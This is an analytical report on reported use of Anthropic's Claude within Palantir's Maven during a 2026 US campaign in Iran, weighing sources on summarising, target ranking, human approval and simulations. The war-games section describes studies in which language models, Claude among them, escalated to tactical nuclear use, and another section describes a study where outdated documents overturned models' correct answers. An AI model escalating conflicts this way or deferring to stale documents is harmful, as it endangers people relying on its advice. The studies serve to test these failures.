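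### How a summary goes wrong

Omissions are the hardest failure to notice. In the invented example, Claude's answer left out the cousin, and its wording would not have shown a reader that anything was missing. The software that selects passages for the model can also cause an omission. If the informant mentions his cousin on page 1 and the tunnel on page 4, the software may pick only the passage from page 4. A better model wouldn't help, because it wouldn't receive the passage about the cousin either.

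Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested how well software can catch omissions. They made 80 pairs of summaries in which one summary included a fact from the source, such as a quantity, a qualification or the reason for a decision, and the other left it out. The best existing method they tried scored 0.64 at telling the two apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

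Karkehabadi and colleagues' own method changes a fact in the source and measures whether a language model then becomes less likely to write the same summary. If it does, the summary probably contained the fact. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the model, but only about 0.6 after they corrected for the effect of merely rewording the source. They used fairly small open models as detectors, and they measured how hard omissions are to find, not how often current models make them. Still, the user has to specify which fact to look for, and an analyst who already knew that would have little need for the method.

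Invented detail is easier to catch, because there is something on the page to check. The 15 kilometres in the example might appear in none of the 60 reports. A language model produces text that fits what came before it, and a distance fits well in a sentence about a tunnel. References help, but the model writes those too. Palantir's manual says that the company has instructed the model to cite its sources and that users should verify the answers. Opening each reference uses up some of the time the summary saved, which matters when a command is striking hundreds of targets a day.

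The third failure is to repeat an outdated record accurately. Suppose the summary takes the fuel store from the 2019 report, but the building has since become a clinic. The reference would still check out, because the report does describe a fuel store.

*HoH* (2025), a benchmark built around outdated information, found that search tools returned an outdated document more than half the time. Models tend to accept the documents they are given. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They asked models for the current answer, first without any documents and then with one outdated document attached. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without a document, but the outdated document overturned 74 of those answers.

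In those tests, the model already had the right answer and abandoned it. Claude would have had no such information about most buildings in Iran, so it would have had even less to check an old record against.

Ahmed and colleagues found that putting dates on the documents helped open models only a little. Stating when the old guidance had stopped applying worked, and the largest Qwen model they tested then switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. But someone has to have noticed the change and recorded it, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed a change at the school in Minab, according to Defense One.

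## Flagging targets: the Washington Post report and its critics

After reading a summary, an analyst still has to decide whether anything in it is worth bombing. On 4 March The Washington Post reported that Claude had a part in that step too. Its article is probably the most specific public account of AI proposing targets in this war. Within weeks, writers who had studied Maven replied that language models don't propose targets, though the two accounts conflict less than they appear to.

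### What the Post's sources claimed

The Post spoke to three people "familiar with the system" and reported how many of them stood behind most of its claims. It also varied its wording about what exactly did the work:

| Claim | People | What the Post credits |
|---|---|---|
| It helps provide real-time targeting and target ranking for operations in Iran | Three | Maven |
| During planning for a possible strike, it suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance | Two | "Maven, powered by Claude" |
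| Most parts of the military use it daily | Two | Claude, "paired with Maven" |
| It speeds up the campaign and turns weeks of battle planning into real-time operations | One | "The pairing of Maven and Claude" |
| It evaluates a strike after the strike has begun | One | "The AI tools" |

Two people support the claim about hundreds of targets, and both were describing the planning before 28 February. The claims about speed and evaluating strikes come from a single person.

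The Post wrote that Maven, "powered by Claude," suggested hundreds of targets. The phrase would fit equally well if Claude picked the targets and Maven only displayed them, or if Maven's older software picked them and Claude let planners ask for the list in English. The Post didn't put the phrase in quotation marks, so it may be the reporters' own.

Wired could not independently verify even that Maven relied on Anthropic's models. Other evidence has largely settled that it did, including Emil Michael's statement in September that Maven's work had moved to other companies' models. What Maven's users did with Claude is still in dispute.

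A day after the Post's report, Bloomberg published *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), by Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven. It cites people familiar with the operations who said that Claude was working well and had become central to them. They apparently didn't tell her that Claude proposed targets. Manson also describes Claude as "among" the language models installed on Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's complaint that the Pentagon had depended on one vendor. If Maven had other models, one of them could have done some of the work that the Post credits to Claude. But Michael was in a better position to know than most people, and CSIS also names only Anthropic.

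Other outlets soon simplified the Washington Post's account. The Jerusalem Post left Maven out of the key sentence, which made it seem that Claude had suggested the targets by itself, and wrongly credited the report to the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* said that Claude helped generate around 1,000 ranked targets on the first day. The Washington Post's sources had described hundreds of targets, suggested during planning. The figure of 1,000 is the number of targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours, regardless of how they had found them. The Washington Post's opening sentence, reprinted in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), encouraged this confusion by presenting advanced AI as the means by which the military hit so many targets so fast.

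The Journal reported that AI tools were helping to "pick targets", and people also cite that sentence as confirmation of the Post's report. It refers to "AI tools" in general and doesn't mention Claude, so it isn't evidence about Claude in particular. The long summary of the Journal's article in The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support* doesn't mention Claude either, and credits machine vision with finding "vast numbers of targets". Vincent Carchidi, the defence analyst who calls Claude an add-on, credits the sentence to the Journal in Forecast International but to the Post in the shorter version he wrote for Defense One. The Journal is the correct source, since Political Wire's *How AI Is Turbocharging the War in Iran* (2026) quotes the sentence on 8 March under the Journal's headline.

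### The case that Claude doesn't propose targets

The historian Kevin Baker gave the fullest rebuttal in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, published in The Guardian on 26 March (Baker, 2026). He argues that the AI that matters in Maven is the older kind, which gives each object it identifies a confidence score. Three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection. The detection then moves across a row of on-screen columns, one for each stage of the targeting process, like a task in project-management software.

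In Baker's account, Claude is part of a layer that Palantir added in late 2024 so that analysts could search and summarise intelligence reports in plain English. Baker says no language model detects targets, processes radar, merges sensor data or pairs weapons with targets.

Baker's list of what Claude doesn't do barely overlaps with the Post's list of what Maven did with Claude's help. The Post's sources said Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A language model could help with all of these tasks without processing radar signals if other software or a person had already found the sites. The main conflict is over Baker's description of Claude as a tool for search and summary, if he means that it did nothing else.

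His evidence for that is fairly thin. He openly says that he worked from Palantir's demonstrations, conference talks and training material for military users, and that there are "real limits" on what a civilian can know. These sources show how the product works in general, but they can't show what CENTCOM's staff built with it.

Palantir's own examples also include more than search and summary. CSIS describes a Palantir blog post from March 2026 in which an outside AI system's detections flow into Maven, where users can ask an AIP assistant about them. In another example from the post, an assistant receives detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps. A vendor's blog post is weak evidence of what happened in a war, but it shows that Palantir was offering a language model that makes recommendations based on detections.

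Carchidi goes further than Baker and says outright that Claude doesn't directly recommend targets. He makes this statement in brackets in Forecast International, without giving a source, and he acknowledges that his picture of Maven is partly speculative. He also isn't an independent witness, since he takes the point about the age of Maven's software from Baker.

Carchidi attributes to Shashank Joshi of The Economist the claim that Claude coordinates Maven's other modules. If it does, the Post's sources may have been describing the same thing. In software of this kind, a user makes a request in ordinary language. The language model selects the tools it needs, such as a search of recent detections or a database query, then runs them and writes an answer from the results. A planner who asked for targets this way would get a list that Claude had compiled, although other software and other people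 had found all the targets on it.

Manson, who has her own sources on the campaign, takes a position between the two camps. On a 27 March podcast, Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), she said that language models "aren't finding the targets through computer vision" but are speeding up the processes that allow a quick decision. (The wording comes from an AI-generated transcript.) Her account agrees with Baker about detection but doesn't rule out the ranking described in the Post's report.

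### Three ways to get a ranked list

In a hypothetical case, a planner in Tampa wants to clear a route for bombers and asks Maven for the air-defence radars that cover it, the most dangerous first. Maven lists 140 sites in that order, each with coordinates. Two people who saw this later tell a reporter that Maven, powered by Claude, suggested 140 targets. Their description leaves unclear which part of the work Claude did.

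Claude may have done very little. The planner might have used the filters on the map, and Maven's older software might have scored the sites, while Claude summarised a few of the attached reports. The two witnesses, or the reporter, would then have credited Claude with the output of the whole platform. That would have been an easy mistake to make in a week when the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was widely reported. Baker explains it with the scholar Morgan Ames's idea that some technologies attract attention and credit that belong to the things around them.

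Alternatively, Claude may have sorted what computer vision had found. AIP can pass Claude the labels and locations as text, along with reports about the same places. Claude would then have had real influence, because staff would probably look at the site ranked third well before the site ranked 130th. Sean Batir, the former Maven technology chief, described a similar use to Manson. But he left government in 2025, so he can speak about how such models were meant to work in Maven, not about what CENTCOM did in February 2026.

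The remaining possibility is that Claude looked up targets that people had already entered in the intelligence directorate's database. A language model can turn a request for "radars that cover this route" into a database query and present the matching entries. The coordinates would come from those entries. "Suggested" would overstate Claude's role in this case, since an analyst might have entered the site years earlier.

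The lookup best explains the precise coordinates, because a language model working from text can't measure where a building stands and has to copy the position from somewhere or make it up. There is also some evidence that people use Maven for lookups. The Journal's article, as The Decoder summarises it, gives the example of a user asking for every missile launcher near a hospital. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations. A lookup therefore seems the most likely explanation, quite possibly with Claude doing some ranking as well. None of these accounts describes Claude discovering a target in raw imagery.

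Some of the disagreement may be over the word "target", since an officer mindful of its legal meaning and a person talking to a reporter could use different words for the same entry on a screen. CENTCOM's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI generates "points of interest" for analysts. Manson said on the podcast that when US forces were helping Ukraine in 2022, they called what they passed on "points of information", a label that stopped just short of the legal definition of a target.

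A few kinds of evidence would separate the three explanations:

- If AIP kept logs of the planning sessions, they would show whether Claude received detections, queried a database or wrote a ranking. RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* reports that supporters of military AI count such records in its favour, because somebody could audit them. The Pentagon would have to release them or let someone in to look, since Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude.
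- The date on each target's record would show whether the site was in the database before anyone asked Claude about it.
- The switch to other companies' models offers a test after the fact. If Maven's older software did the ranking, the same request should produce nearly the same order with a different language model attached. If Claude did it, the order would probably change.

Failing all that, one person describing what they typed and what appeared on the screen would help more than another source calling Claude "central".

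### What the speed figures measure

Reports about AI in this war tend to put several numbers side by side as if they measured the same thing. They don't:

| Figure | What it counts | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Targets struck by the whole US force | 86 seconds |
| 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks | Targets struck by the whole US force | About 3 to 5 minutes |
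| 1,000 decisions an hour, a goal from 2024 | Targeting decisions by a team of 20 | 3.6 seconds for the team, 72 seconds for each person |
| 5,000 targets a day, an official's estimate | Capacity with computer vision and language models | 17 seconds |

The first day's figure doesn't show how fast Claude worked. The suggestions the Post reported came during planning, and staff can spend months on a list of targets that aircraft and missiles then strike in a day. The Journal gave "months of planning" as one reason for the speed of the attack, alongside AI and the size of the force.

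Baker writes that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps set the 2024 goal for the Scarlet Dragon exercises. His 72 seconds is close to the 86 seconds between strikes in Iran only by coincidence, because his figure is per person and the 86 seconds is for the whole force. The matching whole-force figure for the exercises is 3.6 seconds, so the first day of the war went at one twenty-fourth of the pace the corps was aiming for. If 20 people had shared the first day's targets and worked all 24 hours, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. That is only an illustration, because CENTCOM hasn't said how many people reviewed the list or over how many weeks.

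The official who talked to Manson for her book estimated the 5,000 targets a day, which is five times the 1,000 that computer vision alone allowed. On those figures, the United States could have struck as many targets as it did on 28 February without a language model. The pace then fell to 300 to 500 targets a day once the campaign had settled down, according to a CSIS figure cited in *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). The strike totals don't show a fivefold gain, though Claude could still have been useful by letting fewer people do the work.

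The official's baseline of fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision is also doubtful. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, described the first day in Iran as "nearly double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. If he meant the number of targets, then US forces struck roughly 500 in a day in 2003, long before Maven. They needed far more people to do so, and the official may have been thinking of a team of a fixed size, or only of targets that staff find and strike on the same day.

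Estimates of how many fewer staff Maven requires also vary considerably. Hvylya, summarising The Economist, reports that Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the 18th Airborne Corps, said the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. The corps's exercises suggest a hundredth (20 people compared with about 2,000), but only for the cell that handled urgent targets.

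A single source told the Post that Maven and Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Military leaders made a more modest claim to the Journal, according to The Decoder, saying that AI could cut planning from weeks to days. Neither newspaper gave measurements comparing the same task with and without a language model.

### Who approves a target

In the 11 March video in which he praised AI tools, Cooper also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He said AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Hawkins had already told Manson that the tools don't make targeting decisions, and that choosing a target is a rigorous legal process involving commanders. According to Defense One, Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

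These assurances don't contradict the Post, which reported that Maven suggested targets and never claimed that it approved them. They also leave open how carefully officers check the targets. They would be true whether an officer studied each target for an hour or clicked through a hundred in a morning. The number of people who have to agree may also vary. Baker says that once an officer has picked a weapon, Maven sends the package either to another officer for approval or straight to execution, depending on who is using the system.

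Critics argue that if targeting moves fast enough, human approval can become a formality. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, makes this case in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). He says that reviewers have so little time that meaningful human control becomes harder to ensure, and that mistakes will follow. He adds that when software does most of the work of combining intelligence, one flaw in its design can affect many targets.

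Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human-rights groups, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Some officers told the Journal, according to The Decoder, that people in the military have a phrase for it, "The computer said to do this." Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the think tank RUSI, said in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo was pushing commanders to create targets more quickly.

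Language models may make the problem worse, because they can recommend something without a clear explanation, as GZERO Media notes. A reviewer can easily check a yellow box around a truck by looking at the truck, but it is much harder to check why Claude ranked one radar site above another. Even if Claude gives a reason, the reviewer can't be sure that it affected the ranking.

In support of the critics, Baker cites a 2005 study by John Fyfe, a US Air Force officer, of how American and British officers ran shifts in the same air operations centre during the invasion of Iraq. The British were slower and reconsidered more, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. Baker concludes that people caught mistakes during the delay. He may be right, but the British also worked under tighter rules of engagement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect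 of time.

Another of Baker's cases suggests that more time would not be enough. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts got the location of a Yugoslav supply directorate wrong. The State Department knew the embassy had recently moved, but the military's database of facilities still had the old address. Several reviews failed to catch the error because each relied on the one before. The process involved people at every step and used no AI.

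Hawkins, who defends the technology, answers the worry about speed by saying that AI does the initial screening of data, which frees analysts to concentrate on verification. This is plausible. If analysts used to spend nearly all their time gathering data, as Drew Cukor estimated, the process could become much faster and still leave them more time to think. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, a developer named Burgos-Herrera says the aim is to give trained targeting officers better data for decisions they still make themselves. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, agrees that humans should stay accountable and thinks AI could improve militaries' record.

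Whether Hawkins or Feldstein is right depends on whether CENTCOM's staff used the hours they saved to look longer at each target or to put forward more targets. Feldstein believes that militaries use these systems mainly to produce as many targets as possible. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If so, faster software no longer gave CENTCOM much of an advantage.

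The answer probably also differs by type of target. Staff could have reviewed a fixed site, such as a headquarters, over months before the war. A missile launcher spotted on a road may be gone in ten minutes, so the worry about rushed approval applies mostly to mobile targets. The most useful figure would be the share of suggested targets that reviewers rejected, which CENTCOM has not published. If it was close to zero, either the suggestions were extraordinarily good or nobody was really checking them.

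### Judging the damage

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks people arguing about who decides are missing the larger risk. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he expects AI that copies existing procedures to repeat the error faster. He told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

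Part of that check is battle damage assessment. Staff can usually see from an image that a missile has gone through a roof. It is harder to tell whether the radar inside still works, and harder still to tell who was in the building. The result affects the next day's planning, because staff may send another aircraft to a target that survived.

The evidence that Claude did any of this is very weak. The Post's one source said that "the AI tools" evaluate strikes, without singling out Claude. According to The Decoder's summary, the Journal described the method in more detail but didn't name Claude either. Software combines images, radar, heat signatures and mass spectroscopy, which identifies chemicals, and produces a list of possible conclusions. This kind of sensor analysis doesn't need a language model. Claude could have summarised written damage reports, but none of the Post's or the Journal's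 sources is reported to have said that it did.

Carchidi's account in Forecast International is confusing about damage assessment. He lists it as one of Maven's three core functions, but his example is the estimated blast radius, which planners calculate before a strike to predict the harm, not afterwards to measure the actual damage.

Letting one system both find the targets and assess the results is clearly dangerous. Baker describes Igloo White, an American operation of the late 1960s that scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh trail, the supply route from North to South Vietnam. Computers in Thailand used the signals to predict where truck convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those places. The North Vietnamese fooled the sensors with recordings of engines and with herds of animals. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks, but reconnaissance flights couldn't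 find the wrecks. The CIA reported that the claims for one year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam.

Maven's users have far better sensors, and they can look at the pictures for themselves. But the US government's headline figure for Iran, over 13,000 targets struck, is a count of strikes, not their effects. Lewis also told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in their AI tools, so they don't get them.

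## Simulating battle scenarios

The Journal's sources named a third job for Claude at CENTCOM, "simulating battle scenarios", but gave no details. No public account has since established which forces took part in the simulations, what the staff wanted to find out, or whether any of the scenarios concerned Iran.

Some retellings were more specific than the Journal's report. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group in New York, placed the simulations "in the lead-up to" the strikes and wrote that the operation had "relied on" Claude for planning, neither of which the Journal's sources had said. The headline of The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic’s Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026) says Claude helped time the attack, but the article's summary of the Journal's report lists only the usual three tasks.

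Kalak's *Anthropic’s Claude used in US operation “Epic Fury”*, on a Moldovan news site, describes Claude as a "calculating hawk". The nickname comes from a study in which language models played out an imaginary nuclear crisis. The study is dated eleven days before the bombing and doesn't concern CENTCOM.

### Three possible meanings

Military staff use "simulation" for several kinds of work, and at least three of them could fit the phrase. Suppose a commander is considering a strike on an air-defence base:

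| Possible meaning | What does the work | What the commander gets |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and comparing courses of action | A language model, prompted by a planner | Several plans in words, with their advantages and risks |
| A war game | People or language models playing each side | A sequence of moves and countermoves |
| Strike-effects software | Equations for blast, fragments and damage | A map of the likely destruction and an estimate of civilian casualties |

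American planners were already using a program nicknamed Bugsplat to calculate the effects of strikes before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The planner enters the weapon, the point of impact and the type of building, and the program calculates the effect at each distance. Blast roughly follows a cube-root rule, so a bomb with eight times the explosive produces the same pressure only twice as far away.

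One simple way to estimate civilian harm is to multiply the number of people in each nearby building by their chance of being hurt, then add the results. If six people are in a house where the chance of being hurt is 50 percent and ten are in a house where it is 1 percent, the estimate is 3 + 0.1, or about three casualties.

A language model is a poor substitute for this software, because it may give a plausible number without calculating it. Claude could have helped in other ways, such as writing code, preparing the inputs or explaining the result. The number of people in a building is often the least certain input, and it comes partly from intelligence, so a bad summary of that intelligence could make the estimate wrong even if the calculation was correct. But none of the reports about Iran describes Claude as connected to strike-effects software.

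### Courses of action in Palantir's demonstrations

A course of action can be as large as a plan to topple a government or as small as a choice of weapon for one tank. Palantir's 2023 video introducing AIP shows a small one. Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* and *Battlefield Chat*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, both describe the video, in which an operator is monitoring eastern Europe:

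1. AIP alerts the operator that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces. The operator asks for more details, and a computer-vision model finds a tank in satellite imagery.
2. The operator asks which enemy units are in the region, and AIP suggests a likely formation.
3. The operator asks for better pictures. AIP sends a Reaper drone, and its video confirms that the vehicle is a T-80, a Soviet-designed tank.
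4. The operator asks for three courses of action. The chatbot proposes attacking with an F-16, with long-range artillery, or with infantry carrying Javelin anti-tank missiles.
5. AIP sends the options up the chain of command, and the commander chooses the infantry.
6. AIP checks whether the troops have enough Javelins and produces a plan with a route to the tank. The commander also orders a specialist to jam the tank's communications.

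The video names three open language models: FLAN-T5 XL, Dolly-v2-12b and a fine-tuned version of GPT-NeoX-20B. Claude isn't one of them. The three models have 3, 12 and 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which was small even in 2023. According to CSIS, the video illustrated capabilities that Palantir was still planning.

The video does not show a simulated battle. Nobody asks what the tank's crew would do if the artillery missed, or how the enemy's commanders would respond to losing the tank. All three options are attacks, because the operator asked for ways to target the equipment. The list does not include waiting, warning the enemy or continuing to watch. Vice complained that the human operator did little more than ask the chatbot what to do and approve its suggestion. Even a careful commander might have trouble choosing an option that was not on the list.

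In a newer example that Palantir published in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated five courses of action. The interface could evidently produce plans with a much better model by then, but the model in this example wasn't Claude either. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that the integrations in a Palantir blog post that month came out of an industry day that Task Force Maven held in November 2025. They show what companies could connect to Maven, but not how CENTCOM's staff used it.

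CSIS quotes Cameron Stanley, a Pentagon official, as saying in March that Maven's users could identify a target, come up with a course of action and act on it "all from one system", where they had previously needed eight or nine. But by "course of action" he may have meant the ranking of aircraft and weapons for a given target, which Maven's recommendation algorithm does without a language model.

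### War games between language models

Military staffs usually hold a war game after writing their courses of action, playing each one against the enemy's likely reactions to find out where it fails. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites earlier proposals to use AI for this step in the US military's planning process. If CENTCOM's staff asked Claude to play the Iranian side, the word "simulating" would fit that better than anything in Palantir's video.

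Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a similar simulation with invented countries. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, two at a time, as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to imitate an accident.

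Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other models. It won all six without a deadline but only two of the six with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64 percent, though it never started an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 was restrained until it faced a deadline, and then won six games out of eight. No model chose any of the eight options to concede something, even when it was losing.

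The rules of Payne's game probably explain part of this result, which sounds alarming for a model that a military command was using to plan strikes. The side that escalates further generally gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins outright. The models had access to the results of every earlier turn, which gave them good reason to escalate. Conceding would usually have lost them territory. The game also differs from advising a general, who has to live with the consequences.

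Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the deadline. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which ran 320 games with four models, offers some support for that effect. In the ordinary version, 65 percent of games ended in war, compared with 100 percent when the models knew the game would last exactly ten rounds and 42.5 percent when they could communicate.

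A short instruction can also change the results considerably. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to play eight countries over 14 simulated days. They scored each action from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. The average score fell by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, when they told the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, cut the score by 48 percent.

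Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result suggests that users can control escalation, at least in this game. But they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, and a planner wouldn't want a model that avoided escalation by giving up those goals.

Payne's figure of 86 percent may be closer to the result in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) than it looks, because it counts whole games rather than single answers. In the benchmark, Claude chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 9.56 percent of its answers under the standard wording. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model that made such a choice independently on 9.56 percent of turns would make it at least once in 80 percent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.9044¹⁶ ≈ 0.80). This calculation is only an illustration, because the two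 studies define their nuclear options differently and turns within a game aren't independent.

Results like these apply only weakly to planning at CENTCOM. In the games, the model plays the head of state and its choice takes effect immediately. At CENTCOM, a planner could reject Claude's answer or ask again, and a plan would still have to pass review by the weaponeer, the lawyers and the commander. The US campaign was also conventional and against a country without nuclear weapons. Outsiders don't know whether CENTCOM's version of Claude resembled the one Payne tested.

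The sensitivity to wording probably carries over. If a planner asked Claude how Iran would respond to a strike, it might predict a cautious response or a reckless one depending on whether the prompt mentioned a deadline, and either answer could seem convincing. Staff with enough time could detect some of this sensitivity by running the scenario several times with different wording.

### Which meaning fits best

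The sources most likely meant that planners used Claude to write and compare courses of action, perhaps including how Iran might react to each. Someone who watched a planner work through several options with Claude could easily have called that simulating. CENTCOM's process begins with a commander asking for options for a given scenario, which is close to the Journal's phrase. Sean Batir, the former Maven technology chief, named courses of action as one thing language models could help with. Palantir's list of Maven's baseline capabilities, as quoted by CSIS, includes "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution".

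Two days before the bombing, Amodei listed "modeling and simulation" and "operational planning" as separate uses of Claude, and Anthropic repeated both in early March. If the Journal's sources made the same distinction, they may have used simulating battle scenarios to mean something other than drafting plans. The Pentagon often uses "modeling and simulation" to mean numerical models, which Claude could have written code for. But both statements cover the whole department, and Amodei's also covers other national security agencies, so the simulations they mention may not have involved CENTCOM.

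The Jerusalem Post quotes Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, as calling CENTCOM one of the commands most willing to experiment with new technology, which would make a war game with Claude fairly plausible. But he suggested that Claude's role in the strikes was probably focused on open-source intelligence.

The evidence that CENTCOM used Claude for courses of action therefore comes mostly from what Palantir's software was built to do, and nobody who saw one of CENTCOM's simulations has described it publicly. The staff might have used Claude this way every day, or only tried it in an exercise and never used the results to plan a strike.

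## The claim that Claude located Ali Khamenei

On the day the Journal's story appeared, other writers were already crediting Claude with a part in the strike that killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, in Tehran on the morning of 28 February. According to some accounts, an Anthropic model worked out where he would be. But finding a particular person was not among the three tasks that the Journal's sources listed. People who knew about the operation have told reporters a fair amount about how the CIA and Israel found him, and none is known to have mentioned Claude.

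### From the same campaign to "a key role"

The weakest version of the claim, that Claude's reported use and Khamenei's death were part of the same campaign, is true. Goreja (2026), writing in India's Business Standard, relayed the Journal's report that the US military had used Claude in its strikes, then noted that Khamenei's death was announced hours after the attack began. Goreja drew no closer connection between the two. Free Russia Forum's *NYT and WSJ* (2026) also put the two stories under one headline but presented them as separate reports from two newspapers on different subjects.

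On 1 March, the Algemeiner combined reports from the Journal and the New York Times. Citing both, it wrote in its opening sentence that Israel and the United States had used an AI system and CIA intelligence "to help plan and time" the strike on Iran's leaders. Neither report supports this by itself. The Times credited the timing to the CIA, which had learned of a meeting, while the Journal described what CENTCOM generally uses Claude for. Combining them gave Claude part of the credit for the CIA's work. It also implied that Israel had used Claude, which the Journal's sources had not said.

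Other outlets then turned from the timing of the strike to the choice of target. According to All Israel News' *US military used Claude AI in Iran strikes*, Claude "allegedly played a key role in targeting" Khamenei and dozens of senior officials. The article cites the Journal and Axios, neither of which connected Claude with Khamenei. On 2 March, Top Indian News' *AI-Powered Strike On Iran* carried the allegation in its headline and credited the Journal with reporting that Claude had "helped a lot". Neither outlet identified anyone who had made the allegation.

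### The claim that an Anthropic model predicted his movements

The most specific claim about finding Khamenei comes from an opinion piece published by Rudaw, a Kurdish media network, after the April ceasefire. It says that Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, "reportedly" predicted the exact moment he would be above ground by studying his habits and intercepted communications. The piece also claims that Mythos broke into Iranian communication networks seconds before the strike to blind his security teams. It names no report or person as the source for any of this.

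The dates make the claim very unlikely. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, and only to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026). An earlier version may have existed inside the company in February, but there is no sign that the Pentagon had received it, let alone made it the "cognitive core" of Maven, as Rudaw reported. The story also features hacking, which Mythos became known for in April, so the writer probably projected that month's news back onto February.

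Searches in Arabic turn up no report that Claude located Khamenei, but they turn up very few reports about Claude and the war at all, so the claim could still have started in Arabic-language media. Al Majalla's *أنثروبيك"... شركة ذكاء اصطناعي حظرها ترمب واستخدمها جيشه ضد إيران*, dated 2 March, describes Anthropic in its title as the company that Trump banned and his army used against Iran. Its account of Claude's work is close to a translation of the Journal's, with the same three tasks, although it too changes "uses" to "used". The Saudi daily Okaz cites American reports that the Pentagon relied on Claude, in a system developed with Palantir, to analyse intelligence and suggest priorities and weapons. It describes AI as planning almost every strike, a sweeping claim that is not specifically about Khamenei.

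### The claim that AI ran the whole operation

The strongest version of the claim is that Claude and other systems carried out the killing more or less by themselves. This version was online by 1 March, the day of the Journal's report, so it did not develop gradually from the weaker ones.

That day the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC posted *Unveiling the first high-level assassination operation led by AI* (Xia, 2026), an English version of a Chinese account. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, carried nearly the same text under a title saying that Claude and Palantir had killed Khamenei. Xia calls the strike the first of its kind in history that AI had completely dominated, and says the Journal reported that AI had become "the true decision-maker, tracker, and executor". The Journal's story about Claude contains no such claim.

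Much of the rest of Xia's account conflicts with what reporters later established. Xia places Khamenei in a command post deep underground, but he was at his complex in central Tehran. Xia attributes the final attack to drones flown by software from two American companies, Anduril and Shield AI, whereas the sourced accounts describe an Israeli air strike. Xia also writes that Epic Fury was a "surgical operation" and not a large-scale bombing, although US forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day.

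Claude's part in Xia's story is smaller than the title suggests. It reads thousands of hours of intercepted Persian communications but doesn't control any weapons. An analyst can ask it which way Khamenei would probably flee if the United States jammed Tehran's electronics and bombed at the same moment. Xia cites no source for the question or for Claude's answer. The only support for Claude's intelligence work is a reference to "declassified documents", which Xia doesn't identify, about the raid on Nicolás Maduro less than two months earlier.

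The text also contains stray numbers that look like footnote markers without footnotes. Palantir's Gotham software appears as "Gotham 5", a 35 follows a sentence about drone footage, and in Coinlive's copy a 24 follows a sentence about Israeli targeting in Gaza. Whoever assembled the article may have copied from a longer referenced text, possibly written by a chatbot, and left out the references.

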